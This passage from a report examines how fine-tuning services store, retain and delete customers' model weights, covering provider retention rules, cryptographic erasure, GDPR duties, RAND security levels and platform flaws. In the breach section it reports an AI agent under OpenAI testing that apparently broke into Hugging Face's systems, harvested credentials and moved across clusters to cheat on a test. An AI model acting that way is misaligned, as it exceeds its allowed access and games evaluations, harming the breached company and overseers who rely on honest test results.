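Deploying the model would add more copies. Global Standard could put the weights in another geography, and each server that answered requests would also hold them. A single deployment can therefore involve several physical copies, and the number could change with demand.

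Even accurate documentation is a poor guide to the stored copies of a model. When Microsoft places a model in the customer's account, the customer learns who may use and delete it, but not how many disks hold it or which internal programs can read it. The number of model names can also overstate the number of copies, because a provider with good compression could store several versions mostly as references to the same data. To establish the real count, an auditor would need to inspect the provider's storage and trace the weights from training to deployment.

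### How many customer models exist

Providers rarely publish the number of customer models. Voutila (2026) wrote in February, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with fine-tuned versions of these two models on Microsoft's service, but didn't say how many customer models there were. Microsoft lists eleven models for fine-tuning, including these two. AWS named five early users of Nova customization, including Volkswagen and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but gave no total.

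OpenAI's figure is older and much larger. In April 2024, it reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the service opened in August 2023. Taking these as 200,000 models and just under 10,000 organizations gives a low estimate of about twenty models per organization in eight months. The number probably varied widely, with many organizations trying the service once and a few training models constantly.

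The earlier example of one job per customer therefore seems low. If each of the 1,000 customers ran twenty jobs and the provider kept three versions from each job, it would hold 60,000 versions instead of 3,000. At 140 GB each, full copies would take up 8.4 petabytes, compared with about 33 TB for rank-16 adapters. OpenAI's 200,000 models would take up 28 petabytes if each were a separate 140 GB file, more than eight times the 3.3 petabytes of language models that Wang and colleagues counted in Hugging Face's public collection. The cost of storing that much data is a good reason to keep adapters or compressed deltas instead, and it makes it less likely that OpenAI kept a complete file for every model. It's still possible, since the size of OpenAI's models isn't public and customers may have deleted many of their fine-tuned models.

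## How long customer models are kept and what deletion removes

OpenAI had hundreds of thousands of customer models, and the number that still exist depends on what the company and its customers have done with them since April 2024. When providers say a model was "deleted", "retired" or "shut down", they can mean any of four events.

| Event | What ends | What may still exist |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment ends | Servers stop running the model | Every stored file |
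| Access ends | The customer can no longer use the model | Every stored file, which the provider can still run |
| The provider deletes the stored file | The model disappears from the customer's account | Backups, copies in other regions, other versions from the same job |
| The data becomes unrecoverable | Nobody can read the weights from the provider's storage | Copies that left the provider's control earlier |

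Ending a deployment or the customer's access doesn't stop a thief who can read the storage system from copying the model, because the file is still there. The order of events can also vary. For example, a provider that destroys a file's encryption key makes the file unreadable before deleting it.

### Microsoft's 15-day rule

Microsoft deletes the deployment of a customized model if the customer created the deployment more than 15 days ago and has sent it no requests for 15 days in a row. The stored model is unaffected, and the customer can deploy it again at any time.

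The rule reduces the number of servers that hold decrypted weights but not the number of stored files. Microsoft's prices have a similar effect. Customers pay an hourly fee for a deployed model even when nobody uses it, so they have a reason to end idle deployments. The fee stops when the deployment ends, and nothing on the bill then shows that the model still exists.

The customer has to delete the stored fine-tuned model separately, which Microsoft says they can do at any time. Microsoft's privacy documentation doesn't include a time limit after which the company would remove an unused model itself, or a retention period for backups after a deletion.

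A customer who deletes a model may also miss some of the copies. In the earlier example, a company trained a model in France and copied one checkpoint to Sweden. Muralidharan explained that the copy survives if the company deletes the original. Microsoft's portal doesn't list the copy, so somebody would have to remember to delete it too. Keeping separate copies does protect customers from losing a model through one mistaken click.

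### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers train models without help from its staff. A post on the company's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email in which OpenAI says it is "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform". OpenAI is withdrawing the service in steps, after several earlier changes that affected customers' models. The dates below come from copies of *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirements, made between June and November 2026.

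| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| January 4, 2024 | Models that customers made with OpenAI's original fine-tuning interface stop working |
| September 13, 2024 | The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo shuts down, but its fine-tuned versions continue |
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
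| September 28, 2026 | Two older base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, shut down |
| October 23, 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 shut down |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can't train new models |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

OpenAI's 60-day rule and Microsoft's 15-day rule both take effect after inactivity, but neither deletes a weight file. OpenAI's rule stops inactive customers from training new models but leaves their existing models in place.

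The notice on fine-tuning states that customers can run their models until OpenAI deprecates the base model. OpenAI defines a model as deprecated once it announces the model's retirement, often months before the model stops working. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) pointed out that the notice conflicted with practice, since OpenAI had deprecated the October models on April 22 but fine-tuned versions were still answering requests in October. By November 18, OpenAI had added that fine-tuned versions follow the same shutdown schedule as their base models, though the older wording remained further down the page.

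Digital Matters also noted on October 7 that customers had until January 6 to retrain on a base model that OpenAI still supported. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families on January 14. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last possible day will therefore have about eight days to use it. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The list includes no reason for the shorter notice.

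The January 6 date is slightly uncertain. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a technical blog's guide from early December, gives December 15, 2026, as the end of new jobs. On November 18, OpenAI's page still gave January 6, so either OpenAI has since brought the date forward or the blog is wrong.

### Whether a shutdown destroys anything

The October 23 shutdowns appear to have gone ahead. In August, OpenAI scheduled 17 model names for shutdown on that date, six of them fine-tuned versions. By mid-November, none of the 17 was on its list of upcoming shutdowns, and TecAdmin reports that o3-mini and o4-mini shut down on October 23. The October 23 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* covers a scheduling feature and doesn't mention the shutdowns. The evidence that the fine-tuned versions shut down is indirect, consisting of the August schedule and their absence from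 the later list.

Even a confirmed shutdown would show only that access had ended. In August, OpenAI defined a shut-down model as one that is no longer accessible. In November, it narrowed the definition to a model that "no longer accepts requests through the standard API". In both versions, OpenAI tells developers that they may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI could not offer this if it routinely destroyed a model's weights on that date.

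OpenAI's retirement lists, its changelog up to mid-November and its notice on fine-tuning don't mention destroying weights, whether of base models or customer versions. OpenAI may delete retired customer models under an internal policy, but customers can't tell from these documents, so it is safer to assume that the files still exist. Customers can also request deletion of a fine-tuned model through OpenAI's API. However, a company that built a model on confidential records and stopped using it in 2024 may no longer have anyone who remembers to do this.

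### Customer models that outlast their base

Adapters and deltas need their base, so customer models can postpone the date on which a provider could destroy a retired one.

Microsoft lets customers run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o after it retires the ordinary model. Its documentation gives March 31, 2026, as the retirement date for Standard deployments of the ordinary model and October 1, 2026, for most other types. According to Voutila, customers can run fine-tuned versions until March 31, 2027, a year after the Standard deployments ended and eleven weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown. Existing customers could also train new versions until at least the end of September 2026, so they could add new files derived from GPT-4o for six months after Standard deployments ended.

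The arrangement for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini is more open-ended. Training ends when Microsoft retires the base model, and customers can run their versions for another year. Voutila gives dates for the end of training and the end of deployment but none for deleting the stored models. After deployment ends, a customer's GPT-4o model may still be stored, and someone who stole the file might be able to run it even though the customer no longer can.

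OpenAI's schedule also kept fine-tuned models longer than their base models, by 25 days for babbage-002 and davinci-002. If the October entry for GPT-3.5 Turbo covered every version of that model, fine-tuned versions of the June 2023 release could have outlasted their base by more than two years.

The extra storage time matters less for the base model as it ages. A thief gains little from an old closed model once better ones are freely available, and by 2027 GPT-4o may be close to that point. Information that a customer's model learned from medical notes or internal contracts doesn't become less sensitive at the same rate.

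The steps needed to destroy a retired base model depend on how the provider stored its customer models. If it stored them as adapters, it needs to erase the base, its backups and any copies on servers. Every adapter for that base then stops working for everyone, including a thief who already has one, unless someone has another copy of the base. If it stored merged models, it would also have to erase all 3,000 customer files in the example service, and missing one would leave a working model. The same is true of full fine-tunes, although their weights may be further from the original.

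Some developers don't intend to destroy retired models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media in April 2025 that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for future historians, though this was not a policy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. A customer's private version is neither, so customers can't rely on Anthropic's commitment to keep their models available.

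Preserving a base model still affects customers, because it keeps old adapters from ever becoming harmless. A closely guarded archive is a much smaller risk than a base model running on thousands of servers, but customers have no say in how long the archive is kept.

### Retention periods and the number of files

If a service adds λ new versions a month and keeps each one for T months, the number in storage settles at λT. Suppose each of the 1,000 customers in the earlier example runs one job a month and the provider keeps three versions from each job, so λ is 3,000. Without deletion, the provider has 36,000 versions after a year and 108,000 after three. If it deletes each version after 90 days unless the customer is still using it, the total stays at about 9,000, plus up to 1,000 older models still in use.

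Storage costs give providers more reason to delete merged models than adapters. At 140 GB each, 108,000 merged models would take up about 15 petabytes, enough for a provider to notice the cost. The same number of rank-16 adapters would take up about 60 TB, which is cheap enough to ignore. When the base model is public, a thief needs only the adapter to have the customer's full model, so storage costs create hardly any pressure to delete these customers' most sensitive files.

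The table compares the rules of three services. "Not stated" means that the provider doesn't answer the question in the guides discussed here.

| Service | Effect of inactivity | Automatic deletion of the stored model | What the customer can do | Backups after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Deployment ends after 15 days; model stays | Not stated | Delete the model at any time | Not stated |
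| OpenAI | After 60 days without use, no new training (from July 2026); models stay | Not stated | Delete the model through the API | Not stated |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not stated | Not stated | Withdraw the service's access to the customer's own key | Not stated |

None of the three sets an expiry date for stored models in these guides. A provider could easily offer one, for example by letting customers choose at the start of a job how many days to keep each checkpoint. This would be useful for last-epoch checkpoints, which Ran and colleagues' results suggest are the most likely to reveal training data.

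Backups weaken any deletion promise that doesn't mention them. A provider that backs up its models every night and keeps each backup for 30 days still has a readable copy of a deleted model for another month. Keeping backups is a sensible protection against accidents, and if the provider publishes how long it keeps them, the customer loses only certainty about the date when the last copy is gone.

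Courts can extend retention much further. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve records of its models' outputs that it would normally have deleted. The obligation to keep new records ended that September. The order covered conversations, not weights, but a fine-tuned model could also be evidence, for instance in a dispute over whether a company trained it on stolen documents. A provider under a legal hold for a model has to keep the file and its decryption key, even if its usual policy is to delete them.

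### Cryptographic erasure and its limits

The usual reference on removing data is Special Publication 800-88 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose second revision replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. NIST treats data as removed when recovering it is infeasible for a given level of effort, and describes three methods. Clearing protects against simple recovery tools, purging protects against laboratory techniques, and destroying makes the device unusable.

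A cloud provider can't shred a disk whenever a customer deletes a model, because the disk also holds other customers' data and the model may be spread over many disks. Cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key, avoids this problem and can count as purging. Destroying a 32-byte key makes a 140 GB file unreadable, including copies in backups that the provider would struggle to edit and encrypted copies already stolen without the key.

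Destroying the encryption key erases the data only if the provider encrypted the data before writing it to the device, since any earlier unencrypted copy stays readable. The provider also has to destroy every backup of the key. Such backups are common because losing the only key by accident would make a customer's model unrecoverable, so the provider has to balance protection against accidents with the ability to erase.

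Some services, such as Bedrock, encrypt each model with its own data key. The encrypted data key is usually stored beside the model and copied into the same backups. Suppose a customer has four models and deletes one. The provider can remove the model and its data key from live storage, but last week's backup still contains both, and the customer's main key can still unlock them. The backup copy becomes unreadable only when the customer destroys the main key, which also makes the other three models unreadable. To erase one model at a time, the provider must either use a separate main key for each model or keep the encrypted data keys out of the ordinary backups.

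Amazon's key service makes customers wait between 7 and 30 days before it destroys a key they have asked it to delete. During the wait nobody can use the key, but the customer can cancel the deletion. A customer who needs to prove erasure by a certain date has to allow for this wait. Withdrawing Bedrock's permission to use the key takes effect sooner, but the customer can restore that permission, so withdrawing it ends access without erasing the model.

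On Microsoft's service, a key that the customer controls is more useful for erasure than a default Microsoft key. If a default key covers many customers' files, Microsoft can't destroy it to erase one customer's model without making the other customers' files unreadable too.

Even with a key for each customer, erasure can miss several kinds of copy:

- A server that is running the model has decrypted weights in memory and perhaps on its own disk. Destroying the key doesn't affect either copy. Microsoft's requirement that customers delete a deployment before the model helps here, at least for deployments of that particular copy.
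- A merged model from a second round of training still contains the first round, even if the customer has deleted the first model.
- A copy in another region may have a different key, as Amazon's copying feature allows.
- In a storage system that removes duplicates, such as the one Wang and colleagues designed, deleting a model may remove only its references to a shared block of weights. Giving each customer a separate key solves this but prevents customers from sharing blocks, which gives up some of the space saved.

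### What a strong guarantee would contain

A provider can erase only the files it knows about, so a strong deletion guarantee starts with an inventory. For each fine-tuning job, the provider would record the final model, every checkpoint, copies in other regions and accounts, merged versions, optimizer state, temporary files in the training region and any models the customer later trained from the result. Each entry would name the file's encryption key and parent model. If the records have gaps, the methods Horwitz's group developed for tracing which models descend from which might help match an unlabeled file to its family.

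The provider would then encrypt each customer's files with keys that it uses for nobody else, and keep the base model's key separate. After a deletion request, it would end the deployments, clear the weights from the servers, destroy the keys and delete the files. Deleting the files matters even after the keys are destroyed, because somebody may have kept a copy of a key.

The customer also needs reason to believe that the provider did all this. NIST recommends that organizations check the result of an erasure and record it in a certificate that names the equipment, the method and the person responsible. For a fine-tuned model, a useful certificate would list every file in the inventory and when the provider destroyed each key. If a key had existed only inside a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them, the module's log would be fairly strong evidence that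 no copy survived.

No certificate can rule out that someone made an unrecorded decrypted copy beforehand. An independent auditor could reduce that doubt by searching the provider's storage for unlisted weight files, or by trying to restore a deleted model from last month's backup. A readable restored file would show that the deletion guarantee had failed.

### When the law requires erasure

The membership inference experiments showed that weights can reveal something about the records used to train them, which can bring the weights under data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, in certain circumstances, to have an organization erase their personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that whether a trained model is anonymous has to be judged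 case by case. It added that regulators could order the erasure of a model that a developer built with unlawfully processed personal data.

In a fine-tuning service, the customer usually decides which personal data to use, and the provider processes it on the customer's behalf. When the service ends, the GDPR requires the provider to delete or return the personal data, as the customer chooses, and to delete existing copies unless the law requires it to keep them. If the weights count as personal data, this duty covers checkpoints and regional copies as well as the final model. An exception for legal claims lets an organization keep data it needs as evidence.

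A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, along with some of the photos.

If a clinic has trained a model on 5,000 patients' notes and one patient asks for erasure, deleting that patient's notes from the training file doesn't change the weights. The clinic could argue that the weights hold no recoverable information about the patient, which is plausible after a short training run but harder to defend after ten epochs. Otherwise, it can train a new model on the remaining 4,999 patients' notes and delete the old one with all its checkpoints and copies. If the model is an adapter, retraining is usually cheap enough to do several times a year.

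A clinic that uses OpenAI's service will lose that option when new training jobs end in January 2027, unless it moves its data to another provider. Once the GPT-4.1 models shut down, the clinic won't be able to use the old model either, but it will still have to get the weights deleted if OpenAI is storing them.

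## Recorded incidents and security guidance on copies of weights

A stored customer model is a danger only if an outsider can reach it. Security researchers and AI companies have described several cases in which outsiders reached, or could have reached, customers' files on AI platforms. None is a confirmed theft of a closed base model through a customer's fine-tuned version.

### Flaws in Google's Vertex AI

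In November 2024, The Hacker News (2024) reported two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running AI models. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the flaws, tested them in its own Google project (the workspace where a customer keeps its data and models), and described them in detail in *ModeLeak*.

The flaw that exposed stored models could be exploited through a single careless deployment. A model downloaded from a public site can contain code, and when the researchers deployed such a model, its code ran with the permissions of Google's deployment service. Those permissions were read-only but covered every deployed model in the project, including other teams' models, and the researchers were able to copy them all. The second flaw let anyone with permission to run a custom training job access all the project's storage and database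 tables, where a customer might well keep its training data.

The files also show that, at the time, Google stored each tuned language model's adapter as a file that the deployment service could read. Customers couldn't download these models in the ordinary way because Google had disabled the export button for them in its web console.

Unit 42 found adapters in that storage and doesn't mention finding a base model there. If Google kept the base model elsewhere, the flaw exposed only customers' adapters, not Google's own weights. The same attack on a provider that stored merged models there would have taken nearly all of its base model. Unit 42 warns that thieves could use the adapters to replicate a customer's tuning. For a closed model, this overstates the immediate danger because thieves would also need the base model.

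Google fixed both flaws. The tests exposed the models in one project, so an attacker would have needed to get into each customer's project separately. Unit 42 advises companies to let very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones, to check every model before deploying it, and to keep test systems separate from production.

According to The Hacker News (2026), a later flaw in Google's programming library for Vertex AI could send a customer's model files to an outsider's storage if the customer hadn't chosen a storage location. The outsider could then replace the model with a harmful one. Unit 42 lists two affected versions of the library and dates Google's completed fix to April 15, 2026. The files were models that customers had uploaded themselves, so the flaw probably didn't threaten Google's closed weights.

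### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face stores private models as well as public ones, so a break-in there could expose many customers at once. In July 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's internal systems while OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on the test, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

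Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that an intruder had run code on a machine that processes datasets, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. The company didn't mention private models. The lack of evidence of tampering also doesn't rule out copying, since copying a file doesn't change it.

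In its later *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, as reposted in part by skybrian, the company states that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets of solutions to security tests. It also states that the attack affected no other customer-facing models. Private models are customer content, so if the statement is correct, the intruder didn't read them.

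This statement is fairly well supported. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions from logs on an outside machine the agent had used, and compared them with its own logs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the analysis. However, Hugging Face could only study the actions it recovered, and Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing left the environment.

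The incident is also limited evidence about the safety of customers' models, because the agent was looking for the answers to a test. A thief with the same access might have looked for private models instead. Hugging Face has since fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

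### Why the public record is thin

The Fireworks breaches of autumn 2026 may have included an actual theft of customer models, but the accounts of them are second-hand.

Two older leaks cited by RAND came from copies that developers had given to outsiders. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and somebody posted it online in March 2023. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that a model it had shared with early customers had leaked, and blamed an employee of one of those customers. Neither case involved a fine-tuning service or a break-in at the developer, but both are a reason for caution about letting customers take full copies away, because the developer then depends on the security of every recipient.

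A theft of weights could easily go unreported. Copying leaves the original in place, so a provider learns of a theft only from its logs or when the copy turns up elsewhere. Companies often have a legal duty to report breaches of personal data, but a stolen weight file may not count as one. A provider that classifies merged models as ordinary customer data might not realize that the thief has most of its base model.

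Flaws can also exist for a long time before researchers find them. Unit 42's screenshots include work from December 2023, eleven months before The Hacker News reported the flaws. Unit 42 could show that the attack worked, but finding out whether anyone else had used it would probably require Google's logs.

The lack of public reports is some evidence that criminals don't often steal closed models to publish or ransom them. Either act reveals the theft, so some cases would probably have become known. A competitor or an intelligence agency could use a stolen model privately without revealing the theft.

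### RAND's security levels

Security advice depends mostly on expert judgment because so few incidents have been recorded. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable group of attackers than the one before. The report's security measures cover several uses of a model, including customer fine-tuning. The table gives the rules that matter most for copies of weights.

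| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules on copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights as far as practical and log access |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Keep weights only on servers; prevent unapproved copies or search for them regularly |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep weights in a few centrally managed places; let at most 20 people make copies |
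| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state groups | Isolate the storage physically; limit yearly output to a small share of the weights' size |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Disconnect the storage from every outside network, except for copies in production |

RAND presents the levels as rough benchmarks, not a standard. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered level 5 impossible to reach in 2024.

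At level 2, RAND advises bringing all copies of the weights onto a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems, which it calls a prerequisite for many other controls. At level 3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and no one has permanent access.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes letting most people use the weights through software that doesn't give them access to the file. A researcher who fine-tunes a model can send inputs and receive the final layer's results, then send back corrections for that layer and receive the corrections for the inputs. RAND warns that this software must be designed carefully, because a function that returns one weight at a time would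 let somebody copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

### Applying the levels to customer models

RAND's rules for copies apply most directly to full fine-tunes and merged models, which contain all or nearly all of what a thief would want from the base model. That the rules should cover these files is a strong inference from what the files contain.

The level 3 approval rule would be very hard to follow in a service that stores merged models. OpenAI's customers made hundreds of thousands of models in about eight months. Even if they made only 200,000, and each were a merged file, executives would have to approve more than 800 new copies of a closed model every day. RAND allows a fixed number of copies to be approved in advance, but a standing approval for hundreds of copies a day would hardly restrict anything. A fine-tuning job that produces an adapter creates no new full copy, so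 the rule doesn't apply to it.

RAND also recommends storing level 3 weights on machines that no other organization uses, and requiring any supplier that could access them to match the developer's security. Microsoft keeps OpenAI's models in its own data centers. Under this guidance, OpenAI would need to know how Microsoft protects both the base GPT-4.1 model and customers' fine-tuned versions of it.

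Some of the advice works poorly for adapters. At level 3, RAND suggests that researchers who need to run their own code on the weights could do so on a server with a strict output limit, such as 400 KB an hour. At that rate, copying the 140 GB model from the earlier examples would take 40 years, while copying the 0.55 GB adapter would take about eight weeks. The limit therefore gives an adapter only modest protection, and the provider has to rely more on encryption and access control.

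The limit also protects merged models less than it appears to. RAND notes that models work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight, which would reduce 140 GB to 35 GB. For models in which only some parts run for each request, stealing just a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. RAND advises setting limits as if the useful part of the file were at most a tenth of its full size. Alarms require the same caution, because one that reacts only to 140 GB transfers would miss a thief who compressed the model first.

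At level 4, RAND proposes limiting the total output from protected storage to around 5 percent of the weights' size a year. For the 140 GB model, that is 7 GB, or about a dozen rank-16 adapters. A service with 3,000 stored adapters would have about 1.6 TB, and sending them to an outside store would far exceed the limit. It could instead keep them in the same protected area, which RAND allows to be an entire data center, but with separate encryption keys and administrators. The experts argued heatedly over whether such output limits are practical. Answers to customers count toward the total, and a busy service could use up 7 GB on text alone.

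### Later guidance

RAND has since extended its framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers but can't do the same with ideas, which also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. It therefore uses separate levels for the two, so a company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. It also notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

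An adapter for a closed model resembles both, because it is a weight file that mainly reveals parts of the base model's design. A provider considering only its own interests could reasonably guard such adapters less strictly than the base model, but the customer's interests may require more protection.

RAND's original framework excludes models that anyone can download, so it does not cover adapters for those models. A provider that followed the framework would still need a separate rule for customers who fine-tune Llama.

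Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization, which divides information so that few people or systems hold all of it, as the central principle for protecting insights. The principle can be extended by inference to customer models, where it supports giving each customer's files their own key and keeping one customer's administrator out of another customer's store.

In September 2026, Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, published advice specifically about adapters. It addresses the risk that someone has secretly trained an adapter to misbehave, not the risk of theft. It recommends storing adapters privately, identifying each version by a fingerprint of its contents, and keeping a signed record of who trained each adapter, from which base model and on what data. These records could also form part of the inventory that a provider needs to protect and delete its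 files.

Red Hat also recommends loading approved adapters when a server starts and turning off the feature that adds new ones while the server is running. This suits a company that runs a few adapters of its own. A provider with thousands of customers would probably have to load adapters on demand, so it would need to check the signature on each one and restrict which programs can request it.

### Protective measures and their costs

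The table separates measures the guidance recommends from measures that follow from the experiments and arithmetic but that these sources don't directly recommend for customer models.

| Measure | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guard full fine-tunes and merged models like the base | RAND for copies of the weights; inferred for customer versions | Slower copying between regions; fewer engineers able to investigate failed jobs |
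| Store adapters and deltas apart from the base, with different keys and administrators | Inferred | Two systems have to work before a model can answer |
| Merge only in server memory | Inferred; RAND recommends protected hardware for weights in use | More loading after a restart |
| Set an expiry date for intermediate checkpoints | Inferred | Customers can't return to an earlier version |
| Keep an inventory and search for unlisted copies | RAND for copies; Red Hat for records of adapters | Staff time; the inventory would help a thief |
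| Limit who can deploy or copy models | RAND and Unit 42 | Delays for customers and staff |
| Give each customer separate keys | Inferred | More keys to manage; less storage saved by removing duplicates |

Keeping an adapter separate adds little computation. For each d × k matrix, an adapter of rank r adds r(d + k) multiplications to the usual dk. For a square matrix of width 8,192, this is an increase of 0.4 percent at rank 16 and 3 percent at rank 128. The added delay will be larger in practice, because AI chips handle many small multiplications less efficiently than a few big ones, especially when one batch contains requests for different customers.

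Keeping adapters separate can also make a service start faster. At 1 GB per second, a server that already holds the base model can load a rank-16 adapter in about half a second, while loading a stored merged model takes more than two minutes. Providers that merge adapters for heavy users don't need to store the result either, because adding a rank-16 adapter to a 70-billion-parameter model takes about a trillion multiplications, which a modern AI chip can do in well under a second. The main expense is the 140 GB of server memory that each merged model occupies, and storing a copy doesn't reduce that.

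RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported using confidential computing to protect weights in server memory. With this technique, the chip decrypts weights only inside a protected area, where it runs only approved code. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technique promising but not ready for production use on AI chips. A fine-tuning service would also need the approved code to accept customers' adapters, so auditors would have more to check.

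Expiry dates for adapter checkpoints are a security measure, since deleting the checkpoints saves almost no storage. However, a customer may discover after three months that the chosen version fails on certain requests and want an earlier one that has since been deleted. This is a bigger problem if the provider no longer offers training. A reasonable compromise is to delete checkpoints by default after a fixed period and let customers keep any they specify.

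Figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues roughly indicate how fast a provider's own interest in an old merged model fades. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, matching a two-year-old model would take one-eighth of the original computing power. The customer's information in the same file may stay sensitive for longer.

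**Portability.** Customers have good reasons to want a copy of their model, such as a price rise or the end of a service. If the base is public, the provider can hand over the adapter and the customer can run it elsewhere. If the base is closed, a full copy would give away the provider's weights, which could then leak, as happened to Mistral. An exported adapter keeps the provider's weights safe, but the customer can use it only if another service offers the same base and accepts the file. Exporting adapters would also give outsiders examples with known training data, which some privacy attacks need. In practice, a customer of a closed model can be sure of keeping only its data and settings, and has to retrain if it leaves.

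A thief could use a complete list of weight files to find them, so the list needs protection too. RAND also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that no employee has a reason to open, so that any access sets off an alarm. A store with thousands of customer models would be an easy place to hide one. Many of the experts thought such traps were ineffective, so a provider shouldn't rely on them in place of ordinary access controls.

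### Whether copies under one strong control matter

A provider could object that most of this effort is unnecessary, because merged models add little risk if they are protected by the same strong controls as the base model. The formula for shared stores supports this. RAND's level 3 also permits separate copies for training, research and production, and its level 4 permits several protected areas with a copy in each.

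The objection holds for copies that have the same protection, but that protection is harder to maintain for customer models because the service has to do more with them. Customers deploy them, move them between regions, train them further and delete them, and each function needs a program with some access to the files. The Vertex AI flaw worked through one of these programs, Google's deployment service. The service needed to read models to run them, but its permissions covered far more models than any single deployment required.

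RAND also designs its higher levels assuming that some defenses will fail. Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails, and level 4 requires four. A control shared by all the copies is a single layer, however strong it is. Keeping adapters apart from the base model adds another layer, which is probably why Unit 42's researchers obtained adapters but not Google's model.

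A provider that prefers to keep merged files can check whether they add risk by comparing the accounts and programs that can read the base model with those that can read the customer store. Any that can read only the customer store give an attacker another way to steal the base model.
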